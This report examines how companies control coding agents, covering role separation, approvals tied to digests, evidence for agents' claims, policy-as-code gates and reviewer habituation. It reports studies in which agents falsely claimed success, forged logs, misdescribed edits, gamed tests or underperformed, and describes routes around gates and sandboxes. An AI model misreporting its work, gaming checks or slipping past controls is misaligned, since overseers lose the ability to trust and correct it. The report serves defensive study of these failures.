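Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the controls, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. He ran them on eight variants of the system. Effective attack success is the share of bypass attempts that the system permitted, excluding five that could never have run. The table shows the five variants that lead from no controls to the deployed system.

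| Variant | Bypass attempts permitted, of 117 | Effective attack success | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command text | 51 | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full role architecture | 36 | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a file check before execution | 36 | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The simple gate stopped 64 attempts, the rest of the role architecture another 15, and the sandbox another 27. Only the last two steps in the table change one thing at a time, so the study doesn't measure how much the division into roles contributes by itself. It also divides the roles between a model and a program, and its results don't apply to a pair of agents in which one model reviews another.

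The 7.7 percent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the attempts in the real sandbox, and of the 66 that could be evaluated, 5 took effect, or 7.6 percent. The close match is partly luck, because the simulation had predicted that five other attempts in this set would take effect. Jing also ran 88 attempts both with and without the sandbox, which is better evidence that it works. Removing it changed 45 attempts from refused to executed and none from executed to refused.

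The deployed system refused 11 of the 54 normal tasks in the simulation. Jing attributes five of these refusals to an error in the simulation. The other six, or 11.1 percent of the tasks (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 22.2 percent), happened because the gate allowed work in places that the sandbox had closed. A company could avoid many of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of folders.

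The study is not yet peer reviewed, and its sole author, Jing, designed the system, the policy and the tests. Jing assumes that the agent cannot modify the gate, the policy file or the log, so the study does not test R2. It also excludes collusion between agents, and all the tests ran on a single Windows machine.

### How models did with only an instruction

Jing also tested three models without a gate. He gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and asked each to decide 150 of the cases five times. Of 447 readable decisions on dangerous operations, 349 (78.1 percent) permitted the operation. The models also let through 94.7 percent of the bypass attempts.

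In these figures, Jing counted a request for confirmation as execution, reasoning that an agent may approve its own request if no human is present. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored as permitting every dangerous operation even though it asked for confirmation in 32.7 percent of all its calls. If a person had answered the requests, the share of dangerous operations permitted would have depended on how many that person approved.

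Jing counted requests for confirmation the same way for the role architecture, so this rule alone does not explain the gap between the two. However, the models saw only a sample of the cases. Also, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. A company that tries an instruction once and sees the agent ask for approval therefore learns little about whether it will ask next time.

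### Tying an approval to one action

An approval has to refer to the exact content approved. If the finance manager approves a limit of $250 and the coder then writes $2,500 into the same file, the approval should no longer count. Each approval should also work only once. If the company later lowers the limit back to $100, the coder should not be able to reuse the earlier approval to raise it.

Jing learned both lessons from defects in his own system. The first version tied an approval to the description of the action, so the content could change between approval and execution. He fixed this with a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. The gate records the digest when it approves the file, and the executor computes it again before running anything. With the executor's check, the system blocked 90.3 percent of post-approval changes, up from 61.3 percent without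 it.

A later version still accepted some approvals that the agent had already used, blocking 77.8 percent of attempts at reuse. Making each approval valid for only one use raised this to 100 percent. The executor itself records each approval it uses, so a failure elsewhere cannot leave a used approval valid. Tests that ran the actions found both defects, which design review had missed.

Software teams have the same problem with code review. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that without the right setting, a developer can change code after its approval and merge changes that nobody reviewed. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that GitHub records the exact changes the reviewer approved and can dismiss the approval when a new commit alters them.

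*L3M* (2026), a design for an agent harness, applies the idea to building and running software. One agent builds a program but cannot run it, and another receives the program by its digest and cannot change it. In the refund example, the release agent would deploy only the version whose digest the human approved.

### Shared credentials and approvals between agents

Separate roles lose their value if one party can act as another. NHIMG, an industry journal on the identities of software and AI agents, calls a control "only cosmetic" if the agent can change the policy, simulate the approver or reuse the same secret. If the release agent and the finance manager both use a token stored in the project folder, the system cannot distinguish the agent's approval from the manager's.

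*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the authority cut as the smallest number of signers that an attacker must control to produce a valid approval for a false claim. It is one if a single signature is enough, and two if any two of three people must sign. This count holds only if each signer controls a separate credential. If two of the three share a password, anyone who has it can sign for both, and the authority cut falls to one.

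They also tested whether models could be trusted to check approvals. When the approval was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super still requested the protected action in 52.1 percent of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 percent. The tool carried out none of these requests because it checked the signatures itself. In a separate test, the tool accepted a false claim with a valid signature from a compromised signer, because it can check who signed but not whether the claim is true.

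Agents can also defeat separation by passing requests and approvals to each other. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a vendor analysis, argues that several agents with modest permissions can together do something that none of them has authority to do. In the refund company, the planner can create tasks, the coder can edit the limit and the release agent can deploy whatever the reviewer passes. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agents raise the limit without the human R4 requires.

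O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* notes that logs can show one service calling another without showing that anyone authorised the delegation. Similarly, an entry recording that a reviewer approved a change does not prove that the reviewer had the right to approve it.

Claude Code has some protection against this in agent teams. A teammate cannot answer a permission prompt on the user's behalf, and the harness labels messages from other agents so that the recipient does not mistake them for the user's. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier also treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted. However, when a teammate submits a plan for approval, the software approves it immediately in the lead agent's session, according to Anthropic "without the lead reviewing it", so the approval is not evidence of a review. The teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

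For R4, then, the human should send the approval directly to the software that enforces the rule. If the planner reports that the finance manager has agreed, the gate should still require confirmation directly from the finance manager.

### What separation costs

Each agent needs its own context, and the company pays for the text each one processes. Anthropic says the cost of an agent team grows in proportion to the number of teammates, and suggests starting with three to five. Teammates do not receive the lead agent's conversation, so the lead has to repeat any information they need. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as finished, which holds up every task that depends on it.

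Approvals take time as well. If a new commit cancels an earlier approval, the reviewer has to approve the change again after even a small correction. Permission requests from all teammates go to the user of the lead session, and Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance to reduce the interruptions. The company must exclude changes to the refund limit from those operations.

Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents over a team for sequential tasks and work with many dependencies. Raising the refund limit is sequential, because each step needs the result of the one before. The company could reasonably let one agent do both the planning and coding, since neither step checks the other. It should keep the human approval and the release agent's credentials separate, because they stop the coder from putting an unapproved limit into effect.

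## Rules on what an agent may claim and what evidence it must attach

R3, which requires a statement that "tests pass" to cite a test run, is an assertion rule (not a standard term). In programming, an assertion is a condition that the machine checks while a program runs, and the program normally stops if the condition is false. Nothing automatically checks an assertion rule in a rules file, so the coder can write "tests pass" without running anything.

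### The parts of a checkable claim

A claim is checkable if a reader can tell exactly what it covers and where to look for proof. The table gives both for the claim "all tests pass" in the refund change.

| Part | In the refund change |
|---|---|
| Statement | 212 tests passed, with no failures and no skipped tests |
| Scope | The refund test suite at commit 4f2a91c, which sets the limit to $250 |
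| Pointer to evidence | Test run 1884, with its full output |
| Who produced the evidence | The test program on the company's build server, which the coder cannot change |
| Who can repeat the check | Anyone who can read the repository and has the same software versions |

The coder's report might then read: "At commit 4f2a91c, run 1884 of the refund suite on the build server (Python 3.13, test database) ended with 212 passes, no failures and no skipped tests. No test sent a refund through the live payment provider." The last sentence is there because *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a claim also name what remains unverified.

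The pointer should lead to the full output. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent ran a code checker and filtered its output to one line, with the number of files checked and a note that the tool had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." The line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

It also matters who produced the evidence. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes reports in which every positive assertion points to a place in the session's record. It separates evidence that comes from the agent, such as its reflections and tool inputs, from evidence that the environment returns, such as tool outputs. R3 should accept only the second kind, but even that can depend on the agent. If the coder wrote the script that prints "212 passed", the output is no more reliable than the coder's own claim.

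### What would settle each kind of claim

A claim that work is done needs evidence from the place where the work was meant to end up. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request had not changed. In the refund example, a diff (a listing of the changed lines) shows whether the coder edited the file, but "The limit is now $250" is a claim about the running service and should be checked by reading the limit from that service.

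An agent that reports test results must attach the test program's output and proof that the test ran on the delivered version. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports for both development cases, but the final file differed from every version the agent had run. A harness can catch this by storing a digest of the code with each test run and comparing it with the digest of the delivered code.

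Claims of absence, such as "no other code uses this limit", are harder to support because no single record proves them. The coder can cite a search, with its terms and the folders it covered, but a text search misses copies of the number under another name and code in other repositories. An accurate claim would be narrower, such as "a search for `refund_limit` in the source folder found no other use." Renaming the setting and running the full test suite is a stronger check, since any code that still needs the old name should fail if a test reaches it.

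An agent's claim that it did not do something is easier to check, at least if the log is complete. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) treat "I did not modify the config" as supported when no logged tool call touches that file. A script can change a file without the file's name appearing in the log, so it is safer to compare the file's digests from before and after the session.

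An agent that claims "I followed R4" must attach the record that the rule calls for, which is the right person's approval of this exact change. The agent's statement adds nothing to that record. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of such claims. In 27.56 percent of the inaccurate reports it identified, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint, typically by reporting that a condition set by the developer was satisfied when it visibly was not. Some rules have no such record because they depend on judgement, such as a rule that a change be "small". An agent that claims to have kept a change small should give the number of changed lines so the reader can judge.

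### How often agents' reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues give the most direct measurement of how often coding agents' reports contain unfaithful claims. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to log their work, and took one report from each where they could. One author compared the claims in 435 reports with the record of the session up to that point, and another verified the results. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those had two or more.

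"Unfaithful" here covers both claims that conflict with the record and claims that go beyond what the record establishes. The 37 percent is therefore not the share of reports with a false statement, and the study does not give separate figures for the two kinds of claim.

In a second part of the study, Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The agent overstated what its work had achieved in 69.3 percent of them and misdescribed the record itself in 13.3 percent, for example by giving a wrong count or a test verdict that the tool had not returned. The sample includes only problems that users noticed, so it may miss subtler errors.

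Narrower definitions come closer to counting plain falsehoods. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. A program checked the database at the end of each conversation. One airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Agents failed 1,730 of the tasks and claimed success in 616 of those, which is 36 percent of failures and 6.2 percent of all conversations. Advani labelled each failure by the wording of the agent's closing message, so some of the 616 may be true statements about one step of a task that failed at another step. Human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200 failures.

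*AgentSWE* counts a builder's report as unsupported only if the records contradict it. In the tasks of creating and optimising agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A company that can check only some reports should therefore start with those that claim completion. In a separate editing task, 13 of 33 delivered agents made at least one claim about their own actions that the logs, system state or output files contradicted.

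Complaints from users show what the worst cases look like, though they cannot give a rate. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started from 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 models and tools, filtered them with three language models, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. Their labels, which can overlap, include:

- an unsupported claim to have done or investigated something, in 86 incidents (15.7 percent)
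- forged evidence, such as a fake terminal log, in 53 (9.7 percent)
- flawed or unverified work presented with undue confidence, in 50 (9.1 percent)

In one issue, a developer reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had changed a configuration file against instructions, then claimed that it had reverted the file and that the diff showed no changes. The changes were still there. The forgeries matter most for R3, since a forged attachment satisfies a rule that only requires an attachment.

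Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to the agent. Inaccurate reporting occurred in 22.58 percent of them. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes involving inaccurate reports rose, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so the rising share does not mean that false reports became more common. The study also draws partly on SWE-chat, whose labels Yang and colleagues used to find their challenged claims, so the two studies do not confirm each other independently.

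### Real evidence that misses the point

Many of these failures would satisfy R3 as written. In another session from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin in isolation, using a mock client in place of the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. Another agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" because a health check had passed, but the check had run on an older version. Both agents could have cited a real check that passed.

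A careful reader could have caught both errors by comparing the evidence with the scope of the claim. That comparison fails when the agent misreads the task and then writes its own tests. Suppose the coder thinks the $250 limit applies to each item rather than to the whole refund. It changes the code to match and writes a test in which a $240 item goes through without review. The test passes and the report cites the run correctly, but a customer who returns three such items gets $720 without staff review. Codex CLI made this kind of mistake in Dhuri's study, so Dhuri's label "over-claim" does not imply that the agent's statement about its own tests was false.

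A better record of a test run is the remedy when an agent misreports the run, but if the report is true and the test is inadequate, someone who did not share the misreading behind the test should write a better one.

### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest improvement is to have the harness produce the evidence. When the coder reports completion, the harness runs the tests and attaches the full output and the digest of the code to the report. The coder then cannot invent a result, filter the output or cite last week's run. Somebody has to build this and keep the test command where the coder cannot change it, and the company has to pay for every run. It does not help with a bad test, which will miss the same fault on the build server as on the coder's machine.

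A re-run by another party has the same limit. It mainly helps when the first result depended on something specific to the agent's environment, such as a leftover file or a locally installed package. If the test suite is long, the company could re-run only the tests that the decision depends on, such as the refund tests before a change to the refund limit.

Hidden tests, like those Dhuri used, can catch the misreading if someone else writes them from the original request. They take more work than any other remedy because a person has to work out what the request means before the agent starts, which is a good part of the job the company wanted to delegate. The tests can also contain the test writer's own misreading, so when one fails, someone should check the request as well as the code. If the agent gets detailed results after every attempt, it can adjust its code to fit the tests, and they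 stop being an independent check.

Letting the recipient check the outcome may also reduce false claims of success. In Advani's data, agents claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, but in only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Telecom was the only domain where the customer had this access, and its tasks differed in other ways, so the access may not fully explain the lower rate.

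Companies can also have a model check reports against the record, though results vary widely. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that goes through a report claim by claim. It flagged 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model flagged only 60 percent of them, and 79 percent of its flags were correct. Yang and colleagues used their own annotations as the answer key and warn that these may share errors with the checker.

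Other model checkers did much worse. Advani tested how well five older models could tell false successes from real ones, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to take confident closing language as a sign of completion. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts on 99 claims with those of a human coder. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the coder had rejected, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

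These burdens have to be weighed against the harm from a wrong report. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with one took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent and tool time (median 5.57). Avoiding that much extra work hardly justifies a set of hidden tests for an ordinary code change. For a setting that controls how much money leaves the company, correction time is the wrong comparison, because an undetected error loses the company money.

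None of these checks covers what an agent leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared reports with tool logs from SWE-chat and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to omit most actions, but an agent can omit important ones. In one *AgentSWE* run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four regressions that it had recorded for the version it delivered. A strict R3 could make this worse, since the coder can comply by not mentioning tests at all. The company should therefore require every report to state which tests ran, which did not, and which failed.

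### Training models to report their own violations

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to make a model's reports more honest. After answering, the model writes a separate confession that lists the instructions it should have followed and judges whether it followed each one. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation does not reduce the reward the model earned for its answer.

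The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes, which a model might learn to exploit. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually earn more reward. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests, cheating earns more reward on the task. In the confession, denying the cheating might also work half the time, but the model can instead point to the cheat, which the judge can easily verify. If that works more than half the time, the honest confession earns more reward.

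OpenAI researchers tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task required sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate under the same judge, eventually reaching nearly 100 percent accuracy. In a later analysis, training also made the model more likely to admit a violation on most tests. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted to wrong answers without giving the reason for them. The researchers were evaluating their own method.

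A method like this could also teach a model to confess indiscriminately. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) guards against that with its training data, 770 short examples in which a model says whether its previous answer was true. Each question appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that always admits error would be wrong half the time. False confessions are a problem in related work. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours implanted by earlier training. The add-on detected all seven behaviours they tried, and it reported behaviours that were not there about half as often as an earlier method did.

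Other training can undo honest reporting or fail to preserve it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards for checkable answers teach a model to make claims it cannot support, and offers a way to test a reward for this before training. Its experiments use small open models, so its findings may not hold for larger ones. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that when training does not reward the disclosure of failures, runs that share earlier training can still differ in their reporting behaviour. A company that upgrades its model should therefore retest how it reports failures, even if the new version does the work better.

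Confessions are most useful as leads. If the coder confesses that it skipped the refund tests, someone should check the harness's record, which will show whether it did. A confession that reports no violations is weaker evidence, because a model may answer honestly only what the confession asks about. Barak and colleagues also found that models are more likely to miss a violation when it came from confusion than when it was intentional. The coder that applied the limit to each item would probably confess to nothing, since it understood that to be what the company asked for.

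## Compliance pipelines: turning written rules into checks

A compliance pipeline can enforce a rule like R4, which agents may ignore when it is only text. Writing such rules as programs is called policy as code. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* describes a common arrangement in which someone writes the rule in a machine-readable language such as Rego, and a program called a policy engine checks each tool call against it before the call runs.

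### From R4 to a program

The company first has to restate R4 as a condition a program can test: the release agent may deploy a version that changes either the refund limit or the code that selects refunds for staff review only if the finance manager has approved that exact version.

The company then has to choose where to test the condition.

| Point | What a check can prevent there | Main weakness |
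|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call, with a hook or policy engine | The action itself | The request may not reveal what the action will do |
| At commit | A bad change entering the project's history | The check often runs on the agent's machine, and git has an option to skip it |
| At merge | A bad change reaching the main version | The agent may already have acted outside the repository |
| After release | Further harm, if someone reverses the change | Customers may already have received refunds |

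The essential check for R4 runs just before the tool call that deploys the new version, because a number in the coder's working copy doesn't affect refunds until it is deployed. Running the same check at merge would catch problems earlier but could not replace the check before deployment.

In the pseudocode below, `refund_files` stands for a list of the files that hold the limit and the review code.

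```
function check_R4(deployment):
    new  = deployment.version
    live = version_now_running()

    if refund_files(new) == refund_files(live):
        return ALLOW, "refund files unchanged"

    approval = unused_approval(deployment.task, FINANCE_MANAGER)

    if approval is missing:
        return REFER, "finance manager must decide"
    if approval.digest != digest(new):
        return REFUSE, "approval covers a different version"
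    return ALLOW, "approval matches"

function gate(deployment):
    try:
        verdict, reason = check_R4(deployment)
    on error or timeout:
        verdict, reason = REFUSE, "check did not finish"

    saved = record(deployment, verdict, reason, "R4 version 3")
    if not saved:
        return REFUSE
    return verdict
```

Three deployments show how it works:

- **Allowed.** The new version sets the limit to $250, and the finance manager has approved that version. The digests match.
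- **Refused.** The manager approved a version with a limit of $250, but the coder then changed the number to $2,500. The digests differ.
- **Ambiguous.** The limit is still $100, but the coder has added an exception that lets long-standing customers receive larger refunds without review. The program can detect that a refund file changed but not whether the exception falls under R4, so it refers the deployment to the manager.

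The check also sends the manager ordinary limit changes they have not yet seen and harmless edits to the same files, such as a corrected comment. If the manager approves the version, the software stores the approval with that version's digest, and the release agent submits the deployment again.

The `gate` function blocks a deployment if the check crashes, takes too long or cannot save its decision. This is called failing closed. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls it the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. But a broken check then stops all deployments, including urgent repairs, so the company needs a documented way for a person to override it.

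Each record includes the version of R4 that the check applied. The company could also have the software sign each record to make later changes detectable. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a flag-only mode, which logs verdicts without acting on them. For R4, this would show how many harmless edits the check would send to the finance manager.

The company also has to decide what a refused agent does next. Kaptein and colleagues describe a block that ends the task. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model-based classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user, returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software escalates to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Letting the agent continue saves work when a refusal was mistaken, but it also gives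 the agent more chances to find a route the gate does not cover.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Some rules cannot be enforced by checking one action at a time. Suppose a support agent at the refund company asks to send `report.csv` to an outside supplier. In one run it built the report from a public price list, and in another from customers' bank details. The request is identical in both runs, so a check that examines only the request must either block both or allow both. Each step may also be within the agent's permissions, since it needs to read customer data for some tasks and email suppliers for others.

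Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy over the whole path, meaning the sequence of steps the agent has taken:

```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

Here π_j is policy number j, and its inputs are:

- `A`, the agent's identity and registered details, such as its purpose and owner
- `P_i`, the path so far, in which each step has a type, an input and an output
- `s*`, the proposed next action, which has a type and an input but no output yet
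- `Σ`, facts shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read restricted data

The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Most policies return only 0 or 1, but some give values in between. For example, if an action sends data outside the organisation, one policy returns the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed, divided by the maximum level. If the maximum is 4 and the bank details are level 3, the email in the bank-details run scores 0.75, and the email in the price-list run scores 0. The policy depends on correct sensitivity labels. It can also raise false alarms, because the email still scores 0.75 if the agent leaves the bank details out of the report.

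Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. R1 fits this form if the company defines writing to the source folder as a type of action. R4 needs the path or a stored record, because the same deployment is allowed after an approval and forbidden before it. A prompt instruction is not a policy in this sense because it does not evaluate anything.

The definition requires the same inputs to give the same result every time, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision from the log. Kaptein and colleagues then combine all the policies into one score for the step:

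```
v_i = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2) … (1 − π_n)
```

This is the probability that the action violates at least one policy, if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so a gate could stop an action that no single policy rates as risky. These probabilities are also hard to obtain. The paper reports no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with, but the product's scores indicate severity and are not calibrated against actual violation rates.

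### Fixed rules and model judgement

Before writing any checks, the company should sort its rules by what could settle them.

| Kind of rule | Examples | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A program can decide | R1; "use pnpm, not npm"; whether an approval matches a version | Refuse violations automatically |
| Someone has to judge | Whether an exception lets larger refunds through; whether one component misuses another's data | Have a model or person review it, and refer doubtful cases |
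| Too vague to check | "Ensure a clean architecture"; "be careful with refunds" | Rewrite the rule first |

A rule can need more than one kind of check. For R3, a program can confirm that the cited test run exists and used the right version of the code, but deciding whether the tests support the claim takes judgement.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a way to combine the two kinds of check. The pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, and the checks belong mainly to the third. If an agent violates a hard rule, the system blocks the action or sends it to a person. A soft rule produces a warning or risk signal, which the system can weigh with other information before allowing or escalating the action.

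Both hard and soft rules can include an assessment by a language model. A hard rule with a fixed threshold covers payments above a set amount. Writing files outside approved folders falls under a soft rule, and a model assesses it because the right answer depends on the task. For destructive shell commands, the sample policy uses the setting `compute_then_llm`, which runs a fixed test first and then has a model assess the command.

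The examples also show how easily a rule can change when it is written as code. In the paper's list of controls, the rule on sensitive files blocks reads of credential files. In the sample code, the rule with the same name requires human approval, so a person could allow the read. Cheng and colleagues call the sample simplified and say they have not validated the framework in production or by experiment. In a real system, though, somebody would have to notice the difference and decide which version the organisation meant.

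Letting a second check overturn the first can reduce wrongful blocks but let more harmful or unwanted actions through. Auto mode's classifier has a fast first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6 percent of the overreaching actions. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

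That may be a good trade for everyday coding, but not for R4. A model can help the finance manager by explaining what an exception does, but it should not be able to cancel a referral. It may misunderstand the task in the same way as the coder. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. A model could likewise mistake the company's original request for the approval that R4 requires.

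### ContextCov

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) tested whether software can automatically turn an existing rules file into checks. ContextCov first splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" applies only to the backend. A language model then rewrites each rule as a complete sentence and sorts it by the kind of check it needs. Finally, a coding agent writes the check, which developers can inspect or edit before using it.

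Some checks are small wrapper programs that intercept forbidden commands before they run. Others examine the code for banned patterns or for connections between parts that should stay separate. Where a rule needs judgement, a language model reviews the change, but it can only issue a warning.

In the experiment, an agent running GPT-5.2 in OpenCode attempted 300 tasks from 12 Python projects under three conditions. It always had the AGENTS.md file in its context. In the first condition it received no other help, in the second another model criticised its changes, and in the third ContextCov's checks reported violations. In the last two, it had up to five rounds of feedback to correct its work.

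| Condition | Final changes with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Criticism from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The rise from 67.0 to 88.3 percent shows that agents correct many violations when a program points them out. Because ContextCov's own checks produced the score, it does not establish that the agents followed the rules as a person would understand them. The agent that saw the checks' output had up to five chances to satisfy them, while the agent with only the prompt was scored by the same checks without seeing their output.

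The checks were also sometimes wrong. People reviewed 384 violations that ContextCov had flagged in the projects' existing code and agreed with 82.81 percent of them. A model, rather than the projects' developers, had written the rules files from each project's documentation and settings, which probably made the rules easier to turn into programs than those in a typical developer's file.

The 50.3 percent figure could be a copying error. Sharma reports the same results for that condition, 151 clean changes out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations, whether ContextCov's checks or the model critic scored the changes. The match could also be a coincidence, but the doubt makes the figure weak support for the paper's claim that criticism from a model made compliance worse.

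An independent test suite showed a gain of 13 solved tasks out of 300, but Sharma did not correct the significance tests for multiple comparisons. The result does at least suggest that the checks did not hinder the work.

### False refusals, gaps and empty compliance

A gate that refused every action would prevent all violations, but it would also block all useful work. Even a low rate of false refusals adds up, because most actions are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are dangerous, and the gate has auto mode's measured error rates. The gate would stop about 8 of the dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes.

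Strict readings of vague rules also cause false refusals. ContextCov turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer had only one folder in mind. Sharma defends this by arguing that a developer can correct a false refusal, whereas a missed violation may go unnoticed. That works if developers respond by making the rule more precise, but if they switch off the check, the company loses the protection as well as the time spent on the refusal.

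A check leaves a gap wherever an agent can achieve the same effect by a route the check does not cover, as happened with the text-only gate in Jing's tests. ContextCov's wrappers work only if the computer finds them before the real program, so an agent can bypass them by calling the program by its full path. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a gate may treat a script as one step and miss what the code in it does.

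Auto mode's general protection against dangerous commands doesn't replace a check written for R4. In the design Anthropic describes, edits inside the project folder, such as the coder's change to the limit, don't go to the classifier, because developers can review them later in the project's history. The default block rules do cover production deployments, but they contain nothing about the finance manager.

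An agent can also satisfy a check without serving the check's purpose. One of the example policies from Kaptein and colleagues allows a high-risk agent to act externally if a human approval appears anywhere in the path. Read literally, this policy would let the release agent deploy a new refund limit because someone had earlier approved an unrelated email. The R4 check avoids this by comparing digests, but if the coder puts the exception for long-standing customers in a new file that is not on the list, `check_R4` finds no change and allows the deployment.

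The company can reduce this risk by checking what the service does as well as which files changed. Before a deployment, software could run sample refunds for different amounts and types of customer through the old and new versions, and refer any difference in the results to the manager. This would catch the hidden exception if the samples included a long-standing customer. As with hidden tests, the agents should not be able to see or edit the samples.

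### Human approval as a gate

Users of Claude Code accept nearly all permission requests. Anthropic first reported a rate of 93 percent, and later 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably for harmless commands.

Anthropic's controlled study is stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding session and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

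Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught only 6 that it missed, so requiring both checks would have blocked 943. However, the testers had none of their own work at risk and might have been more careful if they had. Anthropic also published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

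Reviewers' attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

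Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality. The agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work with fewer comments. The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that requests were waiting longer in a queue, not that reviewers were reading them more carefully.

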